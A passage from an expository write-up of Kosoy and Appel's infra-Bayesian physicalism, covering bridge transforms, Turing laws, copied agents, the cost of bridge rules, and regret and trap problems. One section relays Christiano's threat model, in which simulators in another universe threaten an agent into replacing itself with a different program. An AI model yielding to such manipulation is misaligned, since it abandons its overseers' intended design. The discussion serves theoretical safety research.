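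The other suggestion is to use a loss function that counts only copies in "baseline reality", meaning copies that nobody is simulating. This would give the Cartesian answer in the example, but such a loss can't depend only on which of the agent's own replies are realised. When the simulation continues, the universe runs everything on tails that it would run on heads, plus the agent's replies to tails. The monotonicity principle therefore requires the loss from refusing to be no higher on tails than on heads, where it is 0, but counting only the real copy would make the loss on tails 1.

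The loss function therefore has to refer to other programs too, and Kosoy and Appel describe it as non-selfish. Their article has a construction that might help, although they introduce it to let the loss depend on things the agent can't observe. It uses a program that computes how the agent's surroundings change, and a history counts only as far as the universe runs both this program and the agent. A simulation of the agent alone would then stop counting at the first change in its surroundings that the universe hadn't computed. But if the predictor also simulated the surroundings, its simulation of the agent would count as before. Kosoy and Appel don't define a loss that separates real copies from simulated ones in general, or prove that such a loss would recover the Cartesian result.

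### Describing the predictor as a guesser

Translating into a causal law doesn't give the Cartesian answer in this example. The theorem for causal laws applies to the translated law, but the physicalist theory can't give the agent an infinite reward for contradicting a guess, because a loss below 0 counts as 0. If a contradiction has a loss of 0, the adversary may prefer to guess wrongly. Suppose it guesses that an agent that pays will refuse. On tails the debt remains, for a loss of 1, and on heads the agent contradicts the guess, for a loss of 0. The expected loss is 0.5, the same as for refusing, so the agent has no reason to pay.

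Adding 1 to every loss except the one for a contradiction removes this incentive. If the agent pays, its expected loss is now 1.1 under a correct guess and only 1 under a wrong one, so the adversary guesses correctly. Refusing has an expected loss of 1.5, so the physicalist agent pays. The expected losses for paying and refusing are each exactly 1 higher than in the Cartesian theory.

This works because the claim that the predictor runs the agent's program is no longer part of the hypothesis. If the predictor does run it, the hypothesis leaves out the fact that made the two theories disagree.

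### A population of copied robots

Kosoy has also sketched how a Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent could deal with being copied. In her sketch, a population of robots all follow the same policy, and the environment sometimes turns one robot into several. Each robot remembers its own history. She scores the policy by the expected utility of a robot picked at random from the population at a late time.

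In her example, each robot is in state 0 or state 1 and has three actions. Action c puts the robot in either state with probability 1/2. Action a duplicates a robot if it is in state 0, and action b duplicates it if it is in state 1. Suppose 1,000 robots take action c, and about 500 end up in each state. If they all take action a next, there will be about 1,000 robots in state 0 and 500 in state 1, so two thirds of the robots will remember that c led to state 0. If they take action b instead, only a third will remember this. The apparent probability of an outcome therefore depends on what the robots do afterwards, which can't happen in an ordinary environment.

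Kosoy's solution is a hypothesis with an adversary that picks a time n and guesses the robots' policy up to that time. The environment simulates the population under this guess, picks one robot at random from those that exist at time n, and shows the agent that robot's observations in order. The agent goes to Nirvana if it contradicts the guess or once time n has passed. Nirvana now gives a reward of 1 per round.

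This hypothesis is consistent with what the average robot sees at any time. Kosoy assumes that the agent can learn it, in which case the population's average utility at late times will be at least close to the best that the hypothesis guarantees. She thinks this guarantee equals the highest average utility any policy could achieve, but she hasn't verified this. She expects the same conclusions to hold for any fixed way of weighting the robots.

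Averaging loss over copies can lead to a different choice from the best-off-copy rule. Suppose the agent in the debt example cares about the average loss of its copies, and the simulation continues. If it refuses, then on tails one copy has a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 0, for an average of 0.5, so its expected loss is 0.25. If it pays, its average loss is 0.1 on tails and 0.2 on heads, so its expected loss is 0.15. The agent therefore pays, whereas the best-off-copy rule would make it refuse.

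But if the predictor runs ten identical simulations and each has the same weight as the real copy, the expected loss is about 0.05 for refusing and about 0.19 for paying, so the agent refuses. The number of simulations makes no difference under the physicalist rule, which counts copies with the same history only once. The two rules also differ on whether creating a copy can be bad, since an additional copy with a miserable life makes the average worse but can never increase the physicalised loss.

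## Recovering the Cartesian loss for an agent that has a computer

Kosoy's proof that the physicalist and Cartesian losses are equal allows the agent a computer only if the computer just repeats what the agent did on histories the agent has already been through. A useful computer also runs other programs. Turing reinforcement learning is Kosoy's name for the study of agents that face an environment and can also run programs and see their outputs. She told Filan that the physicalist theory started from this set-up. In her view, Turing reinforcement learning already deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a computation could settle, and physicalism adds nothing on that subject.

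A computer complicates the translation from Cartesian to physicalist hypotheses because the agent could use it to run its own code. A physicalist agent may count such a run as part of its life, whereas a Cartesian agent sees only an output on a screen. Even if the agent runs only other programs, its beliefs about them may be correlated with its own behaviour, for example if one of them is a copy of its code with the variables renamed.

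Kosoy and Appel therefore add a condition they call "no entanglement". The agent's policy must not affect the probabilities of the other programs' outputs, and those outputs must not rule out any policy.

### Turing environments and Turing laws

Suppose someone connects the button machine to a computer that holds a program r, whose output is 0 or 1. If the agent presses left first, it asks the computer to run r, and the lamp lights if the output is 1. If the agent presses right first, it declines to ask and the lamp stays dark. After asking, the agent should press left if the lamp is lit and right if it is dark. The correct press has a loss of 0.1, for asking, and the wrong one has a loss of 1. An agent that declines has a loss of 0.3 whatever happens next. Before it asks, the agent believes that r outputs 1 with probability p, which is between 0.5 and 0.8.

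A computational universe is now a pair (z, y), where z gives the outputs of all the programs that don't involve the agent and y is the agent's policy. Γ₁ is the set of possible values of z, and Γ is the set of all pairs of a member of Γ₁ and a policy. In the example, Γ₁ has two members and there are 32 policies, so Γ has 64 elements. The physical state is still a destiny.

In the theory without a computer, a single measure w over destinies describes an environment, and a policy y selects the destinies D(y) that are compatible with it. A Turing environment uses a measure w(d, z) over pairs of a destiny and an assignment of outputs. Under a policy y, it gives the pair (d, z) the mass

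κ(y)(d, z) = w(d, z) if d is in D(y), and 0 otherwise.

The measure must meet two conditions:

1. For every policy y, the sum of w(d, z) over all z and all d in D(y) is exactly one.
2. The sum over z of [the maximum over y of (the sum of w(d, z) over d in D(y))] is at most one.

Under condition 1, each policy leads to a probability distribution over destinies and outputs. Let m(z, y) be the total mass on output z under policy y, so that the sum of m(z, y) over z is one for each policy. Condition 2 requires this sum to stay at or below one even if we choose the policy that maximises m(z, y) separately for each z. Both conditions can hold only if, for each z, m(z, y) is the same for every policy. Adding condition 2 therefore makes the probability of each output independent of the agent's policy.

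If p is 0.6, the example has the following measure. Each entry is the mass of a single destiny, which does not depend on the last press.

| Destinies that begin with | r outputs 1 | r outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-light | 0.6 | 0 |
| Left-dark | 0 | 0.4 |
| Right-light | 0 | 0 |
| Right-dark | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Any policy that starts with left selects one destiny from each of the top two rows, and any policy that starts with right selects one from each of the bottom two. Either way, output 1 has total mass 0.6 and output 0 has total mass 0.4.

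A Turing law is an imprecise version of the same thing. It has a set of kernels of the form κ and maps each policy y to the closed convex hull of their values κ(y). The example's law has one kernel for each p from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Separating the outputs from the response to the policy

To turn a Turing environment into a physicalist hypothesis, Kosoy and Appel split it into a belief μ about the other programs and a response φ to the policy. Proposition 4.2 states that this is always possible. The formulas in Kosoy's proof are

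μ(z) = the maximum over y of (the sum of w(d, z) over d in D(y)),

φ(z, y)(d) = w(d, z)/μ(z) if d is in D(y), and 0 otherwise.

For a Turing environment, all policies give the same sum, so μ(z) is the probability of z. φ(z, y)(d) is then the probability of the destiny d given z and the policy. In the example with p = 0.6, μ gives the output 1 a probability of 0.6. If the output is 1 and the agent asks, the lamp lights under φ with probability 0.6/0.6 = 1.

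The maximum matters for kernels whose total mass is below one, because these can give z different masses under different policies. The split isn't unique for such kernels, since we can sometimes halve μ(z) and double φ(z, y). But the product μ(z) · φ(z, y)(d) always equals κ(y)(d, z), and Kosoy shows that the resulting physicalist hypothesis depends only on this product.

The translated hypothesis is

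Θκ = μ ⋉ ⊤ ⋉ φ,

where ⊤ is total uncertainty over policies. We get its members by drawing z from μ, then choosing a policy in any way, and then drawing a destiny from φ. The choice of policy may depend on z, so a member of Θκ can correlate the two. However, every policy remains available whatever z turns out to be.

The hypothesis draws z before the policy is chosen so that the policy can vary with z. This is possible only because the probability of z doesn't depend on the policy. Choosing the policy first and then drawing z and the destiny together from κ(y) would give the same distribution for a fixed policy, but the bridge transform would then give the wrong result. In the transform's test, the function s may assign a different replacement policy to each z. Suppose the agent declines to ask. The test might then move all the mass on output 1 to a policy that would have pressed left at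 left-light, and all the mass on output 0 to a policy that would have pressed right there. If the hypothesis didn't allow the policy to vary with z, the candidate would fail the test, and the transform would treat the reply at left-light as realised even though the agent never got there.

For a Turing law Λ, the translation ΘΛ is the closed convex hull of the hypotheses Θκ for all kernels κ that fit the law, meaning that κ(y) is in Λ(y) for every policy y. Many of these kernels are mixtures of others, but the mixtures add nothing to the hull. By Proposition 4.3, if κ is a mixture of κ₁ and κ₂, then Θκ lies inside the same mixture of Θκ₁ and Θκ₂.

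The inclusion can be strict. Suppose that under κ₁ a left press always lights the lamp and under κ₂ it never does. An even mixture of the translations can pair one policy with κ₁ and another with κ₂, so that the lamp always lights for the first policy and never for the second. If we mix the kernels before translating, the lamp lights half the time for both. The convex hull already contains the mixture of the translations, which is the larger one, so leaving out the mixed kernels wouldn't change the translated law.

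### Two bounds on the bridge transform

The exact formula for the bridge transform of a causal law has no counterpart for Turing laws, because a destiny may or may not show that the universe ran some other program. Proposition 4.4 instead traps the transform between two extreme cases:

[ΘΛ with α = {z} × P(d)]↓ ⊆ Br(ΘΛ) ⊆ [ΘΛ with α = Γ₁ × P(d)]↓.

P(d) is again the set of policies compatible with the destiny d, and the arrow has the same meaning as in the formula for causal laws. On the left, α contains only the true value of z, so every other program is realised. On the right, α contains every value of z, so none is. In both cases, the agent's own replies are open except where the destiny records them. (The main article states the proposition with total uncertainty over pairs (z, y), but the proof uses total uncertainty over policies alone, as the definition of the translation requires.)

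Kosoy proves the left inclusion by checking that a candidate with α = {z} × P(d) passes the transform's test. If s changes z, the new computational universe is outside α and the mass disappears. If s keeps z but changes the policy, the candidate passes for the same reason as under a causal law.

The right-hand inclusion follows from the earlier bound limiting α to what the hypothesis allows, because no policy outside P(d) could have produced d, whatever the other programs output.

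In the example, the transform matches the bound on the left whenever the agent asks. The law never combines an output of 0 from r with a lit lamp. So if the destiny is left-light-left, α can't contain an element in which r outputs 0, which means the universe has run r.

If the agent declines, the destiny is the same for both outputs, and the result depends on the agent's beliefs about r. Suppose a candidate puts mass m on triples with α = Γ₁ × P(d). A function s that changes every output to 0 and leaves the policy unchanged moves all this mass to output 0. The law gives output 0 a probability of at most 0.5, so m can't exceed 0.5. The right-hand bound would allow m = 1. The transform would reach that bound for an agent with no idea what r outputs, and would return to the left-hand bound for an agent certain of the output.

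### The same loss from both bounds

The difference between the bounds doesn't affect a selfish agent, because its loss depends only on which of its own replies are realised. The physicalised loss counts a reply to a history as realised when every element of α gives that reply. Elements with the same policy give the same replies even if their values of z differ, so only the set of policies that occur in α matters. That set is P(d) for both {z} × P(d) and Γ₁ × P(d). The fair counterfactual uses α in the same way.

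Consider an agent that asks and then presses left whatever the lamp shows.

| Output of r | Destiny | Size of α, r realised | Size of α, r not realised | Policies in α | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left-light-left | 8 | 16 | the same 8 | 0.1 |
| 0 | Left-dark-left | 8 | 16 | the same 8 | 1 |

Under either bound, the expected loss is 0.1p + (1 − p), which is largest when p = 0.5, where it equals 0.55. The bridge transform lies between the bounds, so its worst-case loss must also be 0.55, the same as in the Cartesian theory.

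The other policies work the same way. An agent that asks and presses the correct button has a loss of 0.1, and one that always presses the wrong button has a loss of 1. An agent that asks and presses the right-hand button whatever the answer has a worst-case loss of 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, at p = 0.8. Declining has a loss of 0.3 under both bounds, even though the universe runs r under one and not under the other.

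Corollary 4.5 states the general result. For every policy π,

Lpol(π, ΘΛ) = V(π, Λ),

which is the same equation as for causal laws. The Cartesian loss function still assigns a number to each destiny, and it ignores z. The corollary assumes that Λ is a Turing law and that every report from the computer matches the output in z or, if the report is about the agent's own code, the reply in the policy.

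Once the two bounds have fixed α, Kosoy's proof repeats the argument for causal laws, except that the physicalist adversary may choose a different policy y for each z. This doesn't help the adversary, because the earlier argument applies to each z separately and choosing another policy can't make unfavourable outputs more likely.

Regret therefore carries over as it did for an agent without a computer. In the example, declining has a regret of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in both theories.

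A selfish agent could get the same numbers by ignoring z. Summing w(d, z) over z gives an ordinary measure over destinies, so every Turing law contains a causal law. In the example, that causal law only requires the lamp to light with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 after a left press. The earlier theorem then gives 0.55 for the agent that asks and always presses left.

For hypotheses in general, Kosoy's Proposition 2.16 compares this shortcut with the alternatives. The bridge transform gives the most information about one group of programs if the rest are also treated as programs, less if their outputs are treated as part of the physical state, and least if they are discarded. For a Turing law and a selfish loss, all three approaches give the same value. The corollary therefore shows that an agent can have beliefs about mathematics and test them on its computer without changing how it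 evaluates a policy.

This doesn't extend to an agent that cares about other programs. Suppose an agent wants the universe to run r, and its loss is 0 if the universe does and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent doesn't ask, the left bound is 0 and the right bound is 1, so Proposition 4.4 doesn't narrow down the true loss.

### A computer that makes mistakes

The assumption that reports are correct also matters, even when the computer is nearly perfect. Suppose the lamp shows the wrong output one time in a hundred, independently of everything else. The Cartesian loss compares the last press with the lamp, so an agent that follows the lamp still has a loss of 0.1.

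The physicalist loss is higher. After a false report, the fair counterfactual no longer applies the policy. The agent's last press also stops counting as part of its experience, so the physicalised loss uses the worst continuation of the first press, which has a loss of 1. The expected loss is therefore 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109.

The gap here is small and shrinks in proportion to the error rate, but it would grow over a long life in which the agent used the computer often. With an error rate of one in a hundred, the chance that a hundred reports are all correct is about 37 per cent, and after a single false report the policy no longer controls any later history. The corollary has no approximate version for real computers, which occasionally fail.

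### When the agent queries its own program

Now suppose a left press makes the computer run the agent's own code instead of r. The problem this causes depends on which history the computer uses as input.

If the input is the empty history, the output is the agent's first press. The agent has just pressed left, so the lamp lights to report "left". If we list this program among the others, condition 2 fails. Policies that start with left give the output "left" a mass of 1, and policies that start with right give the output "right" a mass of 1, so the two maxima sum to 2. This failure is harmless because Kosoy and Appel proved that removing a program from the list doesn't affect the bridge transform if its output is a function of what remains. Without the extra program, the law is an ordinary causal law in which the lamp reports a press that the agent has already made, and the earlier theorem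 applies.

The problem is worse if the input is right-light, a history that the agent can't reach after pressing left. If the lamp lights when the code's reply to right-light is "left", the computer does the same as the predictor described earlier, so no single measure w fits every policy. Removing the program from the list doesn't help this time, because the law that remains isn't causal.

The two theories then disagree about some policies. Take the policy that presses left at every history, with the same losses as before. The Cartesian agent's reply to right-light is "left", so the lamp lights, the second press is correct and the loss is 0.1. The fair counterfactual doesn't impose the policy at right-light, because a copy that remembers pressing right hasn't lived this agent's life. The agent is therefore uncertain what the computer will report and assumes the worst. If the code's reply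 to right-light is "right", the lamp stays dark and the agent presses left anyway, for a loss of 1. The physicalist loss is thus 1 instead of 0.1. (An agent that asks and follows the lamp has a loss of 0.1 in both theories, so the best achievable loss is unchanged.)

In other cases, the agent does count the run as part of its life. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent has a good day, with a loss of 0, or a bad day, with a loss of 1, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change the loss. After seeing the coin, the agent may ask the computer what the agent would do next if the coin had landed the other way. A Cartesian agent has an expected loss of 1/2 whether it asks or not.

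A physicalist agent that never asks also has an expected loss of 1/2. If it always asks, then on a bad day the universe also runs its code on the memory of a good day. This memory contains no action that the agent didn't take and no false report from the computer, so it counts as a history the agent has experienced. The best-off copy then has a loss of 0 on both good and bad days, so the agent's expected loss falls to 0. The agent therefore has a reason to run a simulation of itself even though it has no use for the answer.

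Corollary 4.5 assumes that these cases don't arise. It also excludes programs with quite different code if the agent believes that their outputs will be related to its own, since these are still entangled with the agent. A general-purpose computer can run many such programs, and some of them would be worth running. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with a computer can also reason about building a successor smarter than itself. If the successor's code is based on the agent's own, their outputs are likely to be related, and the corollary doesn't establish whether the physicalist and Cartesian agents would then agree.

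## What a physicalist agent can learn about the physical world

The theorems about recovering the Cartesian loss concern worlds with a Cartesian boundary. In a world without one, Kosoy and Appel expect a physicalist agent to learn faster than a Cartesian agent because its hypotheses about physics are shorter, but they have not proved this. Their argument depends on how much bridge rules slow a learner down, which varies widely between cases.

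### What a bridge rule costs

Bridge rules, which link a Cartesian agent's observations and actions to the physical universe, make its hypotheses longer. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. For illustration, let the laws of physics take 500 bits and the bridge rule 700. A physicalist hypothesis that consists of the laws alone has a weight of about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, while the Cartesian version has a weight of about 2⁻¹²⁰⁰. (Both agents also have to learn the state of the universe, which these figures leave out.)

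The physicalist agent still needs to know where it is, so it looks for places where the universe runs its code. A Cartesian agent can't locate itself this way. Before it has any data, it considers its observations about as likely to come from a random clump of dust in outer space as from a robot's camera, because the bridge rules, which link physical states to observations, are about equally long in the two cases.

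A factor of 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ often cancels out. When a Cartesian agent compares two theories of physics, both need much the same bridge rule, so the ratio of their weights is the same as it would be without one. The Cartesian boundary does more harm when a rival hypothesis exploits the bridge rule or needs only a much shorter one.

### The covered camera

Once a hypothesis includes a bridge rule, referring to pixels adds little to its complexity. This is why a Cartesian agent takes seriously the idea that a towel over its camera would change the fine-structure constant. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the problem of privilege. In its version of the example, the constant changes when every pixel turns exactly the same colour.

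If the exception for black pixels adds ten bits, the hypothesis that includes it has 1/1,024 the weight of ordinary physics. No amount of observation through an uncovered camera can change this ratio, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until all the pixels go black.

The agent could settle the matter by covering the camera with a towel once, but it may never do so. Suppose the exception would bring a permanent loss of 1, while covering the camera would otherwise save 0.0005 by keeping dust off the lens. The risk adds about 0.001 to the expected loss, which is more than the saving, so an optimal agent leaves the camera uncovered and never finds out. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia". In her example, an agent never lifts its left arm because it finds it plausible that doing so will send it to hell.

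Kosoy and Appel estimate that the same exception adds about as many bits to a physicalist hypothesis as there are in the agent's source code. If the code is 1,000 bits long, a hypothesis with the exception has 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of ordinary physics, so the agent covers its camera without hesitation.

### Few mistakes but slow learning

Bridge rules might still matter little to an agent that only makes predictions. In the simplest version of Solomonoff induction, every hypothesis is deterministic and the agent predicts one bit at a time by a weighted vote, so each mistake refutes hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below the weight of the true hypothesis. If that weight is 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, the agent makes at most 1,200 mistakes, and the bridge rule accounts for 700 of that bound. At one prediction per second, 1,200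 consecutive mistakes would take 20 minutes.

Kosoy and Appel reply that the mistakes can come late, and that a single late one can be disastrous. Once the data have eliminated most hypotheses, the remaining ones agree nearly everywhere, and evidence that separates them may arrive slowly.

Their password example shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee good action. If the digits are binary, finding the password takes an average of about 512 attempts for ten digits and about 524,000 for twenty. Yet the agent predicts very well throughout, because it expects each attempt to fail and is wrong only once, when it enters the right password. The limit on mistakes holds even though every extra digit doubles the search.

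Kosoy and Appel also cite Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy's regret bound for Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that repeatedly draws a hypothesis from the agent's current beliefs and plays the arm that is best under that hypothesis. In its standard form, the bound on total regret over N rounds grows as √(H·N), where H is the entropy of the agent's initial belief about which arm is best. The time needed to reach a given average regret therefore grows only in proportion to H, whereas Kosoy and Appel take the bound to mean that learning time grows as the square of the entropy. Bits in a bridge rule add to H only if they affect which arm is best.

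So extra bits can make learning much harder, but it isn't clear that the bits of a bridge rule do. The password is hard to learn because a nearly correct guess is no better than any other wrong guess. But every camera frame gives the agent some information, and a slightly wrong motor command usually still moves something. A physicalist agent also has no advantage in finding the password, because the password is part of the physical state, which every agent has to learn.

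The extra bits may matter more for computation. An agent that tests hypotheses one by one in order of length may have to test 2⁷⁰⁰ times as many if the true one is 700 bits longer. But a physicalist agent has to compute the bridge transform, whose definition involves every function from Γ to Γ. Even for the button machine, where Γ has 32 elements, there are 32³² such functions, or about 10⁴⁸. Shortcuts exist, such as the exact formula for causal laws, but the transform's computational complexity in general is an open question.

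### Rivals with shorter bridge rules

The strongest argument against bridge rules is Paul Christiano's, which Kosoy explained to Filan. Intelligent beings in another universe with simple laws of physics might want to influence ours. They could simulate our agent and write its observations into something easy to describe in their physics, such as the spins of certain electrons. A bridge rule that reads these spins can be much shorter than one that reads a camera. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, the agent considers it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as ordinary physics, and everything the agent has seen fits both hypotheses.

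The simulators can then choose when to make the simulation differ from reality. In Kosoy's example, something terrible happens in the simulation unless the agent replaces itself with a different program. The agent does so and only then discovers that the prediction was false. This counts as one mistake in Solomonoff's sense, but the agent can't undo it. Filan pointed out that the simulators could also threaten the agent with something so bad that it never dares to disobey, and so never discovers the truth.

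The agent could protect itself by acting only when all the plausible hypotheses agree. But if the true hypothesis is 500 bits longer than the leading one, the agent has to count a hypothesis as plausible even when it has only 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the leading hypothesis's weight. With so many plausible hypotheses, it would probably hardly ever act.

Simulators could attack a physicalist agent too, but ordinary physics no longer has to include a long bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel therefore expect that the simulation would not be overwhelmingly more likely, and that waiting for agreement might then work. Kosoy also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe obey something like Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, under which people who share a prior can't knowingly disagree. Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each describes the world from the position of its own sensors. These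 arguments suggest that a physicalist agent would learn more safely, but none of them has been proved.

### Each prior in the other's terms

A Cartesian agent with a rich enough prior might be able to learn physicalism from experience. We can translate a selfish physicalist agent into a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior. To do so, we take each physicalist hypothesis, use the bridge transform to find the histories on which the universe runs the agent's code, and treat those histories as predictions of what the agent will observe.

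That prior has to contain the agent's source code, because nothing else identifies the program to look for. If some hypotheses predict several copies of the agent, the prior also has to contain the loss function, because the loss depends on which copy is best off.

Solomonoff's prior is universal, so it gives every hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any other computable prior gives it. This doesn't show that AIXI is about as good as any selfish physicalist agent, because the fraction shrinks exponentially with the length of the other prior's description, which in this case includes the agent's code. AIXI has no finite code, so it can't describe its own physicalist prior.

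A computable agent can learn about the physical world, but it needs more observations the longer its code is. If its code takes 1,000 bits, the physicalist prior starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Each observation that this prior predicts twice as well as its rivals doubles its relative weight, so the agent needs about a thousand such observations to offset the low starting weight. More intelligent agents tend to need more, because an agent's intelligence relative to the Solomonoff prior can't exceed the length of its shortest description.

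Translating Cartesian laws into physicalist hypotheses also adds the same number of bits, so each kind of agent gives the other's hypotheses little weight. The two kinds of agent can therefore agree about the loss of every policy under every hypothesis and still act differently. Suppose policy P has a loss of 0 under a Cartesian law and 1 under a theory of physics, and policy Q has the reverse. An agent picks P if it gives nearly all the weight to the law, and Q if it gives nearly all the weight to the theory. Which kind of agent learns faster depends on the world. In a world that really had a Cartesian boundary, the physicalist agent would start about 1,000 bits behind.

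As a remedy, Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring description length relative to the agent's own code, which would give both translations short descriptions. An algorithm designed for Cartesian agents could then be made to reason like a physicalist. The definition is circular, because the prior would refer to code that includes the prior itself, but they think quining can deal with that.

However, this remedy seems to bring back the problem of the covered camera. One can start with ordinary physics and locate the agent wherever its code runs, which now gives a short Cartesian hypothesis, then add the ten-bit exception for black pixels and translate the result back into physicalist terms. If both translations add almost no description length, the new hypothesis is only slightly more than ten bits longer than ordinary physics, and the agent again has to take seriously an exception that applies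 when a towel covers its camera. Such a prior would avoid the extra bits for bridge rules but lose the physicalist protection against exceptions based on the agent's own observations.

The penalty might also be different for agents with limited computing power, because a short program can count as highly intelligent by a standard that takes computing resources into account. Kosoy and Appel think a similar penalty might still arise from the number of states the translated environment needs.

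A Cartesian agent with a computer might be able to avoid the penalty by referring to a short program that does the same thing as its own code. In Kosoy's toy example, AIXI has a computer with a halting oracle, which can tell whether any given program will ever stop. AIXI is a short program on such a computer, so it could describe its physicalist prior in few bits. Kosoy told Filan that some Cartesian agents may therefore discover physicalism on their own, though she thinks starting out as a physicalist would still have some advantages.

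### An experiment that costs 0.01

The 2021 article contains no regret bound for physicalist agents, only a conjecture that they can achieve low regret if an experiment that causes little loss reveals the true hypothesis. Kosoy explained to Filan that the agent's loss should then be about the same as if it had known from the start which universe it was in. If the experiment only narrows the possibilities to a class of universes, the agent should do about as well as if it had known the class. She expects a similar result for an agent that can run a computation without incurring any loss.

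For example, an agent might have to build a railway from a new alloy. According to one theory, the alloy expands when heated, so the rails need gaps between them, while according to the other it shrinks, so they need tight joints. The wrong choice has a loss of 1 and the right choice a loss of 0. Heating a sample first adds 0.01 to the loss and shows which theory is true.

| Policy | Loss if the alloy expands | Loss if it shrinks | Largest regret |
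|---|---|---|---|
| Leave gaps without testing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Use tight joints without testing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test, then choose | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Tossing a coin would give a regret of 0.5 under both theories. The test reduces the regret to 0.01, whichever theory is true.

Existing theorems cover this example if each theory is a causal law about what the agent does and sees. The physicalist losses then equal the Cartesian ones in the table. Kosoy and Appel also proved that adding detail to the physical states doesn't change which computations are realised, provided the detail depends on the programs only through what the states already describe. The theories can therefore include the position of every atom in the rails, as long as those positions depend on the agent's code only through its actions and observations. The conjecture is needed for other hypotheses, such as one under which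 the universe runs the agent in several places.

The loss from the experiment also has to be small compared with the prior probability of the less likely theory. An agent that minimises its expected loss runs the experiment only if that probability is above 0.01. If the theory that the alloy shrinks is seven bits longer than the other theory, its probability is below 0.008, so the agent leaves gaps without experimenting. If the alloy does shrink, the agent's regret is 1.

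A longer life makes the test more attractive. Suppose testing takes ten rounds and the wrong joints would still mean a loss of 1 over the agent's whole life. The loss from testing is at most about 0.01 if the discount factor γ is 0.999, and about 0.00001 if γ is 0.999999. In the second case, the agent tests theories up to 16 bits longer than their rivals. A long enough life can therefore overcome any finite disadvantage, but every additional ten bits requires a life about a thousand times as long.

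Shorter hypotheses could improve a regret bound in this way. Removing the bridge rule doesn't affect the choice between the two theories of the alloy, since both would have needed the same rule, but it matters enormously when ordinary physics is 100 bits longer than a simulation hypothesis.

Proving the conjecture would not show that physicalist agents learn faster, because a Cartesian agent would also learn the truth from the same experiment. Comparing how fast they learn would require regret bounds that depend on description length, which in turn require a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel have not yet defined one, but Kosoy told Filan that it could resemble Solomonoff's prior, with programs that consult an oracle whose answers are completely uncertain.

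### What a theorem would need

A general theorem about low-cost experiments would probably need the following assumptions.

1. The universe continues to run the agent after the experiment. For a selfish agent, an experiment that is likely to destroy it isn't low-cost.
2. The agent can trust its memory of the result, which the fair counterfactual only partly ensures.
3. Any computer involved in the experiment works correctly.
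4. The result distinguishes between the hypotheses even in the worst case.
5. The agent can't make an irreversible mistake before it knows the result, and the experiment isn't itself such a mistake.

The fourth assumption is more demanding for imprecise hypotheses than for ordinary ones. Suppose the test on the alloy gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Testing once and making the indicated choice has an expected loss of about 0.11. If the errors are independent, following the majority result of three tests reduces this to about 0.06. But if the hypothesis allows an adversary to make all three tests fail together, the majority is still wrong one time in ten, and the extra tests only increase the expected loss. The theorem would therefore have to restrict how errors can be related. It would also have to exclude hypotheses that differ only in whether some program is running, since no experiment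 can confirm that a program is not running.

Such a theorem would also test the fair counterfactual. If the theorem held for the fair counterfactual but not for the naive one, that would be much better evidence for the fair counterfactual than the single result so far.

A proof would also need a suitable class of hypotheses. Much of ordinary reinforcement learning theory concerns Markov decision processes, which are simple enough to analyse but rich enough to be interesting. Kosoy and Appel suggest looking for a physicalist equivalent, such as a process with imprecise transition probabilities that depend on the outputs of programs.

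### Traps in the physical world

The absence of traps is the hardest of these assumptions to justify. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates traps with a pair of environments in which heaven and hell are swapped, and a physicalist agent cannot learn this pair either. Many traps in the physical world are less artificial, such as cliffs and poisons.

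A physicalist agent can represent its own death as a universe that stops running its code, but it can't learn about death by trying it. Kosoy and Appel note that the agent has never died before, so it must always be uncertain about what follows. It has to infer which actions are fatal from its prior and indirect evidence, and a regret bound can't guarantee that these will be enough.

The physicalist prior removes some imaginary traps, such as a towel that changes the laws of physics, by making them complicated to describe, but it doesn't remove traps that are simple in physical terms. For example, Edward Teller suggested during the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the atmosphere. A physicalist agent could neither dismiss that idea as an exception based on its own point of view nor test it safely.

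One response is to give up guarantees for individual hypotheses and require only that the agent do nearly as well as possible on average under its prior. Kosoy argued against this in an online discussion, because an agent that does well only on average may fail in the actual world. The other participant replied that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work, so an agent can succeed in our world without a guarantee that covers most other worlds. Kosoy thinks that rationality includes some optimism. Early experimenters with electricity knew too little physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Optimism may explain why people take such risks, but a regret bound would need a precise form of it that doesn't lead the agent into real traps.

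About a year after the 2021 article, Kosoy wrote that she had mostly worked on regret bounds for bandits and had made little progress on the open problems of physicalism. Her 2024 thesis and her 2025 paper with Appel both prove bounds for Cartesian agents, and no general regret bound for physicalist agents appears to have been published since. Kosoy has come to think that agents can't in general learn hypotheses about the physical universe, because of traps. Her later definition of learning for physicalist agents therefore requires only that they learn about mathematics.

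## A regret criterion for learning mathematics by simulation

Under Kosoy's later definition of learning, a physicalist agent only has to learn mathematics, by which Kosoy means the outputs of programs. It keeps a fixed prior about the physical universe and never has to find out which universe it is in.

She set out the proposal in an informal note, written after the 2021 article but still using the theory's old name. She calls the definition a candidate for the ultimate standard of how an agent should act. She explains the reasons for each part of the definition but doesn't prove that any agent can meet it.

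### Planning as a mathematical question

Suppose an agent has to send a ship by a northern or a southern route, with a loss of 1 if the ship is late and 0 if it is on time. According to the agent's prior about physics, the weather will follow one of a million patterns, all equally likely. A program takes a route and a pattern and computes whether the ship would be late. It outputs "late" for 400,000 patterns on the northern route and 500,000 on the southern, so the expected losses are 0.4 and 0.5.

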